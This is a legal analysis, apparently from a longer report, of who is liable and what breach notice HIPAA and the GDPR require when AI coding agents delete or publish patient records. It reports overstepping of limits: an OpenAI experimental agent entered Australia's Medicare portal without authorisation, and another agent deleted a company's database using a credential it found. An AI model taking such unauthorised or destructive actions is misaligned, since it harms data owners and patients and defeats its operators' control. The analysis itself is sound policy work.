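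Many claims would fail under the economic loss rule, which usually limits a business to its contract remedies when a defective product causes only financial loss. The Supreme Court adopted a version for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), reasoning that commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties and insurance. In event A, the hospital has lost data and money, but nobody has been hurt and no physical property has been damaged. The hospital could argue that its data are separate property that the agent damaged, but courts have disagreed about whether data count as property.

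The reasoning behind the economic loss rule is much weaker for patients, who never negotiated with the tool maker. The rule would not block a patient's claim if a missing record led to a physical injury. A patient in event B might be able to show only anxiety and the cost of credit monitoring, and courts differ on whether that is enough.

Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers under federal law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain technical information. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early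 January 2027.

California no longer lets a developer or user of AI argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

### OpenAI's liability in the Medicare case

There was no customer between OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal, so OpenAI cannot blame a user for granting too much access or ignoring a warning. The usual arguments for shifting responsibility to the deploying organisation therefore apply to OpenAI itself.

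The portal did have a weakness that made entry possible, but such a weakness is not permission to enter. In the email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

#### Criminal law

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data (section 478.1) or unauthorised modification of data (section 477.2). The law firm Sparke Helmore considered both offences after incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models entered other organisations' systems. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the access or modification, which the firm expects to be difficult if a model acted on its own. Evidence held in another country would make that harder still.

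Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. The Code allows intention to be attributed to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. But prosecutors would need evidence of how people at OpenAI behaved, which the model's actions alone would not provide.

Each offence presents a further problem. Data are "restricted" only if an access control system protects them. If some of the portal's pages were open to guests, as reporters at The Record suggested, some of the data the agent retrieved may not qualify. Section 477.2 also requires at least recklessness about impairing data, and the small test file that OpenAI's email described probably impaired nothing. These difficulties may help explain why, according to the Guardian, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

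#### Privacy law

Under the Privacy Act, organisations that hold personal information must take reasonable steps to protect it from misuse, loss and unauthorised access. This duty falls first on the organisation whose system an agent enters. If OpenAI's agent had brought back patient records, OpenAI would also have held them and might have owed the same duty.

Australians can also sue over a serious invasion of privacy if it was intentional or reckless. Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could easily obtain evidence of what an AI company did or whether it was reckless. In the Medicare case, nobody may have such a claim, since OpenAI and the government both say the agent reached no patient-level records. If the activity logs showed that it did, patients could have a claim, and OpenAI's decision to run an experimental model with internet access but without its usual safeguards would be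 relevant to whether the company was reckless.

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, is concerned that AI companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already," White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Her point is fair for personal information and cyber security, but it is less helpful in a case where an agent broke into a government system and, as far as anyone knows, took no personal information.

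#### The government's response

The government set up a taskforce in addition to its review and the legislation planned for 2027. It has not announced any penalty for OpenAI. Compulsory incident reporting would address OpenAI's slow disclosure but would not determine who pays for the damage.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that staff now report data security incidents immediately, and that the company has a system to intervene when it finds agents capable of unauthorised actions. He accepted that OpenAI should have contacted government officials directly instead of using a technical inbox. These changes are sensible but voluntary, and Australians have no obvious way to enforce them.

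#### The same case under EU rules

The EU's new directive would probably not help in a similar case. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and OpenAI's model was for internal research. A model with internet access can cause damage before anyone buys it, so the exemption makes less sense for it than for a machine locked in a laboratory.

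European politicians have noticed the gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses responsibility for harm during testing with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who works on AI policy. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it, and lawmakers are divided over whether to revive such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

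### Objections to holding vendors liable

Vendors can fairly reply that the customer chose what the agent could access. PocketOS kept a powerful token on a developer's computer, and Sam Newman, a technology consultant whom Willing quotes, attributes the incident partly to such broad, long-lived credentials. He adds that a person making the same mistake would have worked more slowly and might have noticed it in time. A contractor that knowingly gives an agent full rights over a hospital database has little reason to complain about the tool maker.

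This objection is weaker if the customer did not understand the choice. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, and Railway admits that its website did not make this clear. The objection also fails against a patient, who chose neither the agent nor its access. It works better as an argument about how the contractor and the vendors should divide the cost.

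Another objection is that the maker of a general tool cannot foresee every use. Cursor had no way to know whether a storage volume held car bookings, a developer's experiments or cancer records, but it could still recognise that permanent deletion is risky. A harness can pause before any command that deletes a volume.

Harmful commands can be hard to recognise. PocketOS's agent sent a web request to another company's system, which a safety check that looks only for well-known deletion commands could miss. Other requests may have names that don't show what they do. Liability for failing to stop an obvious deletion is therefore easier to justify than liability for every harmful command.

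The objection is stronger for model providers. A provider can train its model to avoid destructive commands, but it usually doesn't control which credentials the customer supplies or whether the harness asks for approval. If the same model worked safely in one agent and deleted data in another, the harness would probably be at fault. The case against the model provider would be much stronger if the model ignored clear prohibitions in many different agents.

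Finally, liability could drive vendors out of health care. A tool maker could forbid hospitals to use its agent, raise its prices, or require so many approvals that developers click through them without reading. Small companies would struggle most to pay a large claim. Hospitals might then be left with older software and fewer people able to repair it, which also puts patients at risk.

This concern is reasonable, but some evidence weighs against the most pessimistic version. HIPAA has made cloud hosts that store patient records directly liable since 2013, and large cloud companies still compete for hospitals' business. The comparison is imperfect because their HIPAA duties are easier to predict than a jury's view of a defective AI agent. The EU directive also limits exposure by excluding hospitals' financial losses, and it lets a company that builds a small software maker's component into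 its product agree not to pass the cost of a claim on to that maker. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, including whether manufacturers can get product liability insurance.

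## The case for liability rules written for AI agents

Product liability requires a defective product, and most other claims require someone who meant harm or was careless. Supporters of special rules for AI agents worry about cases where a claimant can prove neither a defect nor fault. Suppose a contractor has taken every reasonable precaution, but its agent finds an unknown flaw in the cloud host's software and uses it to delete a hospital's records and their backups. Nobody intended the deletion, and a court might not find anyone careless.

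Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a risk that an agent will do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law will hold nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

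Health data law leaves a smaller gap because HIPAA and the GDPR place their duties on organisations, whether a person or a program handles the data. An organisation can also violate HIPAA without knowing it. The remaining gaps mostly concern compensation. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, the GDPR exempts a controller from liability if it proves it was not responsible for the damage, and neither law binds a tool maker that never receives patient data. A rule written for agents would be useful in health care if it closed one of these gaps.

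### An objective standard of conduct

Many laws make liability depend on what the defendant intended. An AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might avoid liability under these laws by letting a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose preventing this with two techniques that courts already use for people and companies.

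A court could ascribe an intention to the program by presuming that it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court could judge the program's conduct by an outside standard, as negligence law does when it compares a defendant with a reasonable person. Where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin would instead require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and implement the program. Where the law is already stricter than that, the stricter rule would stay. In general, people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

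Proponents of such rules argue that the law examines a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. For instance, US prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the defendant understood the effect of the words, because a looser rule could frighten people out of lawful speech. This concern does not apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect.

In event A, where the agent deletes the hospital's live database and backups, a court would presume that the agent intended the deletion, then examine whether the contractor and the tool maker had taken reasonable care. The powerful credential would count heavily against the contractor. In event B, where the agent publishes a test file of patient records, the court would examine how the file came to be in the project folder and what safeguards were in place to stop the agent from uploading it. Ordinary negligence law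 and the Security Rule's requirement of reasonable safeguards already cover most of this.

The proposal would change more where a law requires intent or knowledge, as Australia's computer offences do. Those offences are hard to apply to the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal. HIPAA also makes it a crime to knowingly disclose identifiable health information without permission. If failing to take reasonable care were enough for that crime, a contractor could be prosecuted for event B because it was careless with a test file.

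That is also the main objection, because criminal law usually reserves its heaviest penalties for people who knew what they were doing. A legislature could answer this objection by still requiring intent for prison sentences and applying the objective standard to fines and civil claims.

The word "reasonable" is also vague. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour, a set of precautions that protects any company taking them from liability. They cite a similar idea in a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance, which would have removed the need to prove intent in securities cases unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A safe harbour for health records could require separate backups and human approval for permanent deletion. Contractors would then have a clearer idea of which precautions are enough than they do under the current Security Rule.

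### Employer-style liability

Anat Lior, a legal scholar, compares using an AI agent to employing a person. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The comparison is harder to apply when several companies supply one agent, because it is not obvious which of them is the employer. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Lior's answer is to look at each party's involvement, its power to supervise, and its ability to control the agent's actions directly.

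By this test, the contractor would be the employer in both events because it set the task, could stop the session, and decided which credentials the agent could reach. The tool maker has a weaker connection, but it has some direct control over what the agent does if its own classifier approves commands in place of the developer.

An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee did something wrong. Software cannot be negligent in its own right, so a court would need a standard for the agent's conduct. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability for new technologies recommended judging an autonomous system by the standard for a human helper until such systems outperform people, and after that by the performance of comparable technology. A human engineer who deleted a live database without checking what it was would clearly be negligent, and one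 who published a project folder without checking it for patient records probably would be too.

Under this rule, the hospital in event A could recover its costs without proving that the contractor had been careless with the credential. Patients in event B could also recover without proving carelessness, but only if a court accepted their loss of privacy as harm.

Many scholars doubt that agency law suits software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that a program does not become an agent in the legal sense just because it looks and acts like one. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under common law, though he suggests that the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as they become more autonomous. He also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful where AI systems'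 speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

These doubts are mostly about the legal label. A legislature could make the user of an agent liable as an employer would be, without declaring the software an employee, and the 2019 expert group recommended much the same. Courts can sometimes reach a similar result without new law. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

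Employer-style liability would add little for OCR, since section 160.402(c) already makes the contractor liable for its developer's violations. It would help patients and hospitals more, because they must bring claims under other laws.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the agent caused the harm. The table compares what the hospital would have to prove in a claim against the contractor over event A.

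| Rule | What the hospital would have to prove, besides its loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The contractor was careless, and this caused the loss |
| Ayres and Balkin's standard | The same, but the standard would also apply under laws that now require intent |
| Employer-style liability | A careful engineer would not have run the command |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss |

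Most current proposals for strict liability target AI developers, not organisations like the contractor. Ohm recommended strict liability to the Senate subcommittee. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

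The non-profit Future of Life Institute makes a narrower proposal in its model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm from frontier models (the most capable ones) and would treat developing and releasing them as an ultra-hazardous activity.

In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the design, training and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix the model.

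The argument about hidden evidence is only partly relevant to event A. The hospital wouldn't need to know how the model works to prove that the contractor left a powerful credential within the agent's reach. But to show that the model provider was at fault, the hospital might need internal records of how often the model had deleted data in tests.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would almost certainly not apply to either event, since neither the lost database nor the 1,200 published records would normally count as a catastrophe. The CLAIM Act could apply to both if its final text treats lost data and lost privacy as harm. It could then make a developer pay patients whose records it had never received, which neither HIPAA nor the GDPR does.

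The comparison with other dangerous activities is weak for coding agents. US courts usually reserve this kind of strict liability for activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Coding agents are in common use, and ordinary limits on access would have prevented both events. Ohm himself told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could support some civil claims over AI, because the common law adapts well to new situations.

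Strict liability for developers could also make contractors less careful with credentials, because the developer would pay for the damage. The law could address this by letting the developer recover part of the cost from a careless contractor. The companies would still argue about fault, but the patient would not have to wait for the outcome or prove that either company made a mistake.

### Identifiers and registration

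A claimant also has to know whose agent caused the harm. Services Australia only learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its portal because OpenAI emailed the agency almost three months later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. A service receiving a request from the agent could then see who was behind it, for example when the agent transferred sensitive information.

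In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own number as well as a model name. Others could then look up information about that instance before dealing with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that identifiers could help people respond to incidents and restrict the agent causing harm. Kolt also wants agents to be more visible and argues that this will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

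Identifiers could have helped in event A. Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, treated the agent's deletion request like one from a developer or a script. If a law required agents to identify themselves, a host could hold any permanent deletion by an agent until a person confirmed it. Under such a law, the code site in event B could have detected that an agent was making the project public and traced the agent to the contractor, even if the agent had used the developer's personal account.

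This works only if the request carries the identifier. Coding agents often use the developer's login and command-line tools, so their requests may look like the developer's own. A law could require tool makers to attach an identifier by default, but a user of an open-source agent could remove it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that identifiers could also be stolen or help attackers target an agent's user, and that extending them to all software may be infeasible.

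Requiring identifiers for AI agents would still add to HIPAA, because the Security Rule does not clearly require an agent to have its own identity. A short rule requiring one on systems that hold protected health information would remove that ambiguity, though it would not decide who pays when an agent deletes or exposes records.

Registration would go further by letting a regulator decide which agents may operate. Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 but had not formally introduced it as of 1 July, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). It covers agents that manage people's purchases and accounts on large online platforms. These agents would have to be registered with the FTC, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records of their actions, according to the Office of Senator Mark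 Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The FTC could deregister providers that repeatedly broke the rules.

This draft does not cover a coding agent that repairs a hospital's database, and it leaves unchanged the privacy and security provisions in "certain elements" of HIPAA. A similar register for agents that handle PHI could still be useful, because OCR can penalise the organisations that HIPAA covers but cannot bar a dangerous coding agent from every hospital. However, coding agents change constantly and are easy to build (Valente's central loop is 18 lines long), so regulators would probably have to register only commercial products, and some contractors would use other agents.

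### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A small software contractor may be clearly liable for a lost database and still be unable to pay for it. Lawmakers could require insurance, or set up a fund that pays when nobody else does.

In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to examine compulsory insurance similar to car insurance, with a fund to cover damage that no policy paid for. In 2020, Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to a verifiable financial loss. The Commission did not adopt this plan.

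Such limits matter when one mistake affects many people. If the €1 million limit had applied to event B and all 1,200 patients had qualified, they would have received at most about €830 each. Many would probably not have qualified, because they had lost privacy but no money.

In event A, insurance could cover the hospital's cost of rebuilding its records from laboratories and pharmacies, but it could not recover information that no longer exists anywhere. In event B, a fund could pay patients even if the contractor had gone bankrupt or nobody could identify the agent. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires insurance or provides such a fund, so either would add to health data law.

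Insurers would struggle to set a fair price, because nobody knows how often coding agents delete or expose data. They might charge so much that small contractors stopped working for hospitals. A legislature could start by requiring a modest minimum of coverage and making contractors report incidents, and those reports would gradually give insurers better figures. Insurers could also refuse to cover a contractor that let an agent reach its only backups.

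### Legal personhood

More radically, the European Parliament also used its 2017 resolution to ask the Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and owe debts, and it could in principle give robots a similar status.

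The 2019 expert group rejected legal personality for AI. It concluded that this was unnecessary because the law can and should attribute the harm to existing people or organisations. It also noted that an electronic person would need its own assets to pay claims.

If a coding agent that deleted or exposed health records were a legal person, the hospital could sue it, but the agent would own nothing unless the contractor or the tool maker gave it money. A contractor might give it very little and argue that the agent alone owed the rest of the damages. Personhood could also make HIPAA harder to apply, because only a "person" can be a business associate under that law. A contractor could claim that its agent was a separate business associate with its own duties.

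Recent scholarship mostly looks for alternatives to legal personhood for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent cannot owe duties, so the law has to place them on another party, such as the deployer. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan finds personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

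*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates an agent's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper would reserve legal personhood for humans and entities the law already designates as persons. A court could still treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the developer, the deployer or the user. This resembles Ayres and Balkin's approach, and it would leave the contractor and the vendors to pay.

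Some scholars want agents to have their own legal position. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws, and O'Keefe has argued separately for giving agents legal duties. An agent with duties would not need the rights of a person. In event B, an agent that reliably followed privacy law would have checked the project folder for patient records and refused to publish them.

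*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that advanced agents could comply with existing laws and still do damage, because many individually harmless decisions can be destructive together. A more immediate problem for hospitals is that an agent can break the law by mistake. However well an agent is trained to obey the law, it may delete a live database that it believes is a test copy.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims, because this would give them a reason to cooperate with people. The argument concerns systems that could gain or lose something over time. It has little bearing on a coding agent whose model retains nothing between requests, because fining the agent would neither deter it nor compensate the patient.

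### What legislators have done

California has taken limited action. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The Assembly passed the final version of the bill by 78 votes to 0, and it became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, among its opponents.

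The contractor in event A, the tool maker and the model provider could not defend themselves in a California court by arguing that the agent had acted alone. They could still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Courts may find it hard to separate the banned argument, "the agent did this by itself", from a permitted one, "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do." HIPAA and the GDPR never recognised the banned defence, so the section mainly helps patients and hospitals that sue under state law, especially if the defendant is a vendor outside HIPAA.

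In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make liability claims easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

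The directive would probably have made little difference to the two events. The EU's AI Act treats an AI agent as high-risk only if its use is on a list, and database repair does not appear to be on it, so the disclosure power would not have applied. A patient who sues a hospital or contractor under the GDPR already has an advantage, because a controller or processor that has infringed the GDPR must prove that it was not responsible for the damage. The withdrawal matters more for claims against tool makers that receive no personal data, for which patients still depend on national negligence law and the new product liability rules.

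In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. According to Stanciuc, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 9 October to report incidents and repair any harm, but such a warning gives a hospital no new legal claim.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and it failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report).

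Hawley told the hearing that makers should be responsible if a recklessly designed agent crashed a hospital emergency room. His bill would suit a case where an agent broke into a hospital's system from outside, as OpenAI's agent apparently did with the Medicare portal. It fits event A poorly, because the contractor was entitled to use its own database and had left the credential where its agent could find it. It fits event B even less, because uploading a file to a public site involves no break-in.

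Singapore chose to issue guidance for AI agents instead of liability rules, launching its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as the first in the world to guide companies on deploying agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four areas as limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping end users act responsibly.

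The framework is a best-practice guide, as CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* notes, so a patient could not sue under it. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as particularly relevant to health care providers and the companies that run their back-end systems, which would include the contractor. A court or regulator could use such a guide to decide what a reasonable contractor would have done. That would help with both events, because the duty to protect the records already exists but it is unclear which precautions are enough.

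## Does deleting records count as a breach that must be reported?

An organisation that loses or exposes patient records may have to tell its regulator and the patients within a fixed time. The GDPR counts accidental deletion as a breach. HIPAA's definition of a breach leaves out destruction, so a US hospital may have no duty to tell patients that an agent has deleted their records (event A). If the agent publishes records instead (event B), both laws almost certainly require notice.

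### The two definitions

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration ..." personal data. The deletion in event A is an accidental destruction, and the exposure in event B is an unauthorised disclosure even if nobody read the records.

HIPAA covers the same events with two terms, "breach" and "security incident." eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information. Only the definition of a security incident, quoted in HHS's *FACT SHEET* on ransomware, mentions destruction.

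| What happens to the records | GDPR "personal data breach" | HIPAA "breach" | HIPAA "security incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Included | Not listed | Included |
| Alteration | Included | Not listed | Included, as "modification" |
| Access | Included if unauthorised | Included if the Privacy Rule does not permit it | Included, even if the attempt fails |
| Disclosure | Included if unauthorised | Included if the Privacy Rule does not permit it | Included if unauthorised |

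Under HIPAA, only a breach creates a duty to notify patients. HHS defines a breach as the improper acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information, which leaves out destruction. That limit comes from Congress, since the statute that Bricker Graydon quotes lists the same four acts. HHS would therefore probably need new legislation to add destruction.

### Two readings of event A under HIPAA

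A contractor that wanted to avoid notification would point out that the definition of a breach lists impermissible acquisition, access, use and disclosure, but not destruction. A command that deletes a storage volume opens no records and sends nothing to outsiders. Losing a database certainly compromises its security, but that matters only if one of the listed acts caused the compromise.

The contractor could add that other HIPAA provisions distinguish using PHI from destroying it. For example, a BAA must require the contractor to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if feasible, and to limit further use of any PHI it keeps. On this reading, event A is a Security Rule failure that the contractor must report to the hospital as a security incident, but HIPAA does not require anyone to tell the patients.

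The argument for a breach depends on what the agent did before the deletion. If the agent opened patient tables while looking for the fault, it accessed PHI, and reading more than the repair required would violate the minimum necessary standard. The breach rules would presume a breach unless the contractor or hospital could show a low probability that the PHI had been compromised. A patient's lawyer could also argue that the agent had no authority to read anything with a credential nobody had given it for this task.

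There is a weak argument that the power to delete a database is itself a form of access. The Security Rule does define access that broadly, as the ability or means to read, write, modify or communicate data, but the definition expressly excludes the breach notification rules.

If the agent deleted the database without reading it, the text better supports finding no breach. If it read patient records first, the contractor would have to overcome the presumption that a breach occurred. Deletions that harm patients equally can therefore lead to different duties, depending on whether the agent read the records beforehand.

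This result is odd because a patient whose allergy record has disappeared may need a warning more urgently than one whose address has leaked. The required contents of a HIPAA notice do not suit a deletion perfectly, but they include steps patients should take to protect themselves. After event A, a hospital could use that part to ask patients to bring a list of their medicines to their next appointment. HIPAA does not prohibit a hospital from sending such a letter voluntarily.

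### The ransomware guidance

A ransomware attack is the closest situation on which HHS has taken a position. In these attacks, malicious software usually encrypts an organisation's data, and the attacker withholds the key until someone pays. As in event A, the hospital loses the use of its records, possibly without anyone having read them.

HHS regards the encryption of health records by ransomware as a breach because the attackers have "acquired" the records by taking possession or control of them. *OCR’s HIPAA Guidance on Ransomware Expands Traditional Interpretation of ‘Breach’*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as a wider reading than the usual one. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, points out that HHS wrote in its July 2016 guidance that "a breach has occurred", although under the rule itself an impermissible disclosure only creates a presumption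 of a breach, which an organisation can rebut.

Two other parts of the guidance support notification after a deletion. HHS wrote that a high risk that data will be unavailable, or that its integrity will be harmed, may indicate that PHI has been compromised. It also wanted organisations to notify patients promptly in such cases because delay could affect care and safety. Both points apply at least as well to event A, where the records are gone and buying a decryption key can't restore them.

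HHS relied most on the fact that a ransomware attacker is an unauthorised outsider who gains control of the data, and the comparison fails there. In event A, the contractor already had the records, and nobody controls them after the deletion. Unavailability is an extra consideration in deciding whether an acquisition or disclosure compromised the data, so it cannot replace the acquisition. To extend the guidance to event A, OCR would have to identify some other impermissible access or use, such as the agent's search through patient tables.

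If OCR got that far, the contractor would be in a difficult position because the agent in event A also deleted the backups, and HHS accepts good backups as evidence that an organisation has reduced the risk to its data.

Enforcement has not settled this question. In April, HHS (2026) announced settlements of four investigations into ransomware attacks that affected more than 427,000 people, bringing its completed ransomware investigations to 19. In at least one of the four, according to Security Boulevard's *Health Entities and Ransomware* (2026), OCR alleged that the attackers also copied data on 244,813 people from Assured Imaging, a medical imaging company. Such copying would be a breach even without the wider reading of "acquired". Settlements also leave the legal theory untested in court.

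Encrypting health records may not remove the duty to report a breach by a coding agent. HIPAA requires notification only for "unsecured" PHI, which excludes records encrypted to HHS's standard. But HHS explains that full-disk encryption protects a laptop only while it is switched off. Once a user logs in, many such systems automatically decrypt files for that user, and therefore also for the user's coding agent.

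### Event B and the four factors

The upload in event B is an impermissible disclosure, so it is presumed under the rules to be a breach. To avoid notification, the hospital or contractor would have to assess at least four factors and show a low probability that the records were compromised.

The first factor is the nature and extent of the PHI, including how easily someone could identify the patients. The test file contains real records, which presumably include names, dates of birth and diagnoses. The result might be different if the developer had replaced names with random codes and kept the key elsewhere, although rare diagnoses and exact dates can still identify people.

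The next factor is who received the information without authorisation. If the agent had sent the file to another hospital by mistake, that hospital would have had its own duty to protect it. But a public code site is open to anyone, including criminals and programs that automatically copy new projects.

The third factor is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the PHI. The code site may have figures on visits and downloads. The contractor's best evidence would be reliable figures showing no visitors between the upload and its removal. Having no record of visits either way would not be enough, because the contractor has to demonstrate a low probability that the PHI was compromised.

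Mitigation is the last factor. The contractor can take the project down and ask the site to delete any stored copies. Deleting only the file may leave it in the version history, where visitors can still open it. If strangers have already downloaded the records, the contractor cannot get reliable promises that they will destroy their copies.

Together, these factors point clearly to notification. The contractor might avoid it if the file was public for only a few minutes and complete records showed that nobody opened it. It could not rely on the absence of harm to patients. According to JD Supra's *How to Analyze a HIPAA Breach*, HHS replaced the test of significant financial, reputational or other harm in 2013 with the more objective question of whether the PHI had been compromised.

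### Can the good-faith exception cover software?

HIPAA excludes some honest mistakes from the definition of a breach. One exception covers unintentional acquisition, access or use by a workforce member or a "person acting under the authority" of a covered entity or business associate. The person must have acted in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and the mistake must not lead to further impermissible use or disclosure.

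A coding agent does not itself qualify, because a program is not a "person" under HIPAA and good faith is hard to define for one. The contractor has a stronger argument that the developer accessed the records, using the agent as a tool. The developer is a workforce member who acted in good faith and did not intend to open the patient tables.

That argument could work for event A if the developer had authority to work on the live database. It would be much weaker if the developer's authority covered only a test copy and the agent found a live credential by itself. The contractor would also have to account for the records the agent sent to the model provider in prompts. Without a BAA, sending them was a further impermissible disclosure, and the exception would not cover it.

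The exception does not apply to event B, however the contractor describes the agent, because the upload disclosed records to outsiders. Another exception applies when an organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information, but anyone can save a file from a public site.

### Deadlines

The GDPR sets a much shorter deadline for telling the regulator than HIPAA does. Under the current Article 33, as summarised in Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk is high.

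| Duty | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor tells the hospital | Without undue delay | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days |
| Hospital tells the regulator | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely | For 500 or more people, at the same time as the patients; for fewer, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| Hospital tells the patients | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days |
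| Hospital tells the media | No general duty | Within 60 days, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state |

In event B, a US hospital would have to notify HHS and all 1,200 patients within 60 days, and the media too if more than 500 of the patients lived in one state. Under the GDPR, a hospital would have to report both events. In event A, losing all its patient records would put treatment at risk, so the hospital would also have to tell the patients. If the hospital could restore everything from a backup within minutes, the risk might be low enough that it would only need to keep an internal record.

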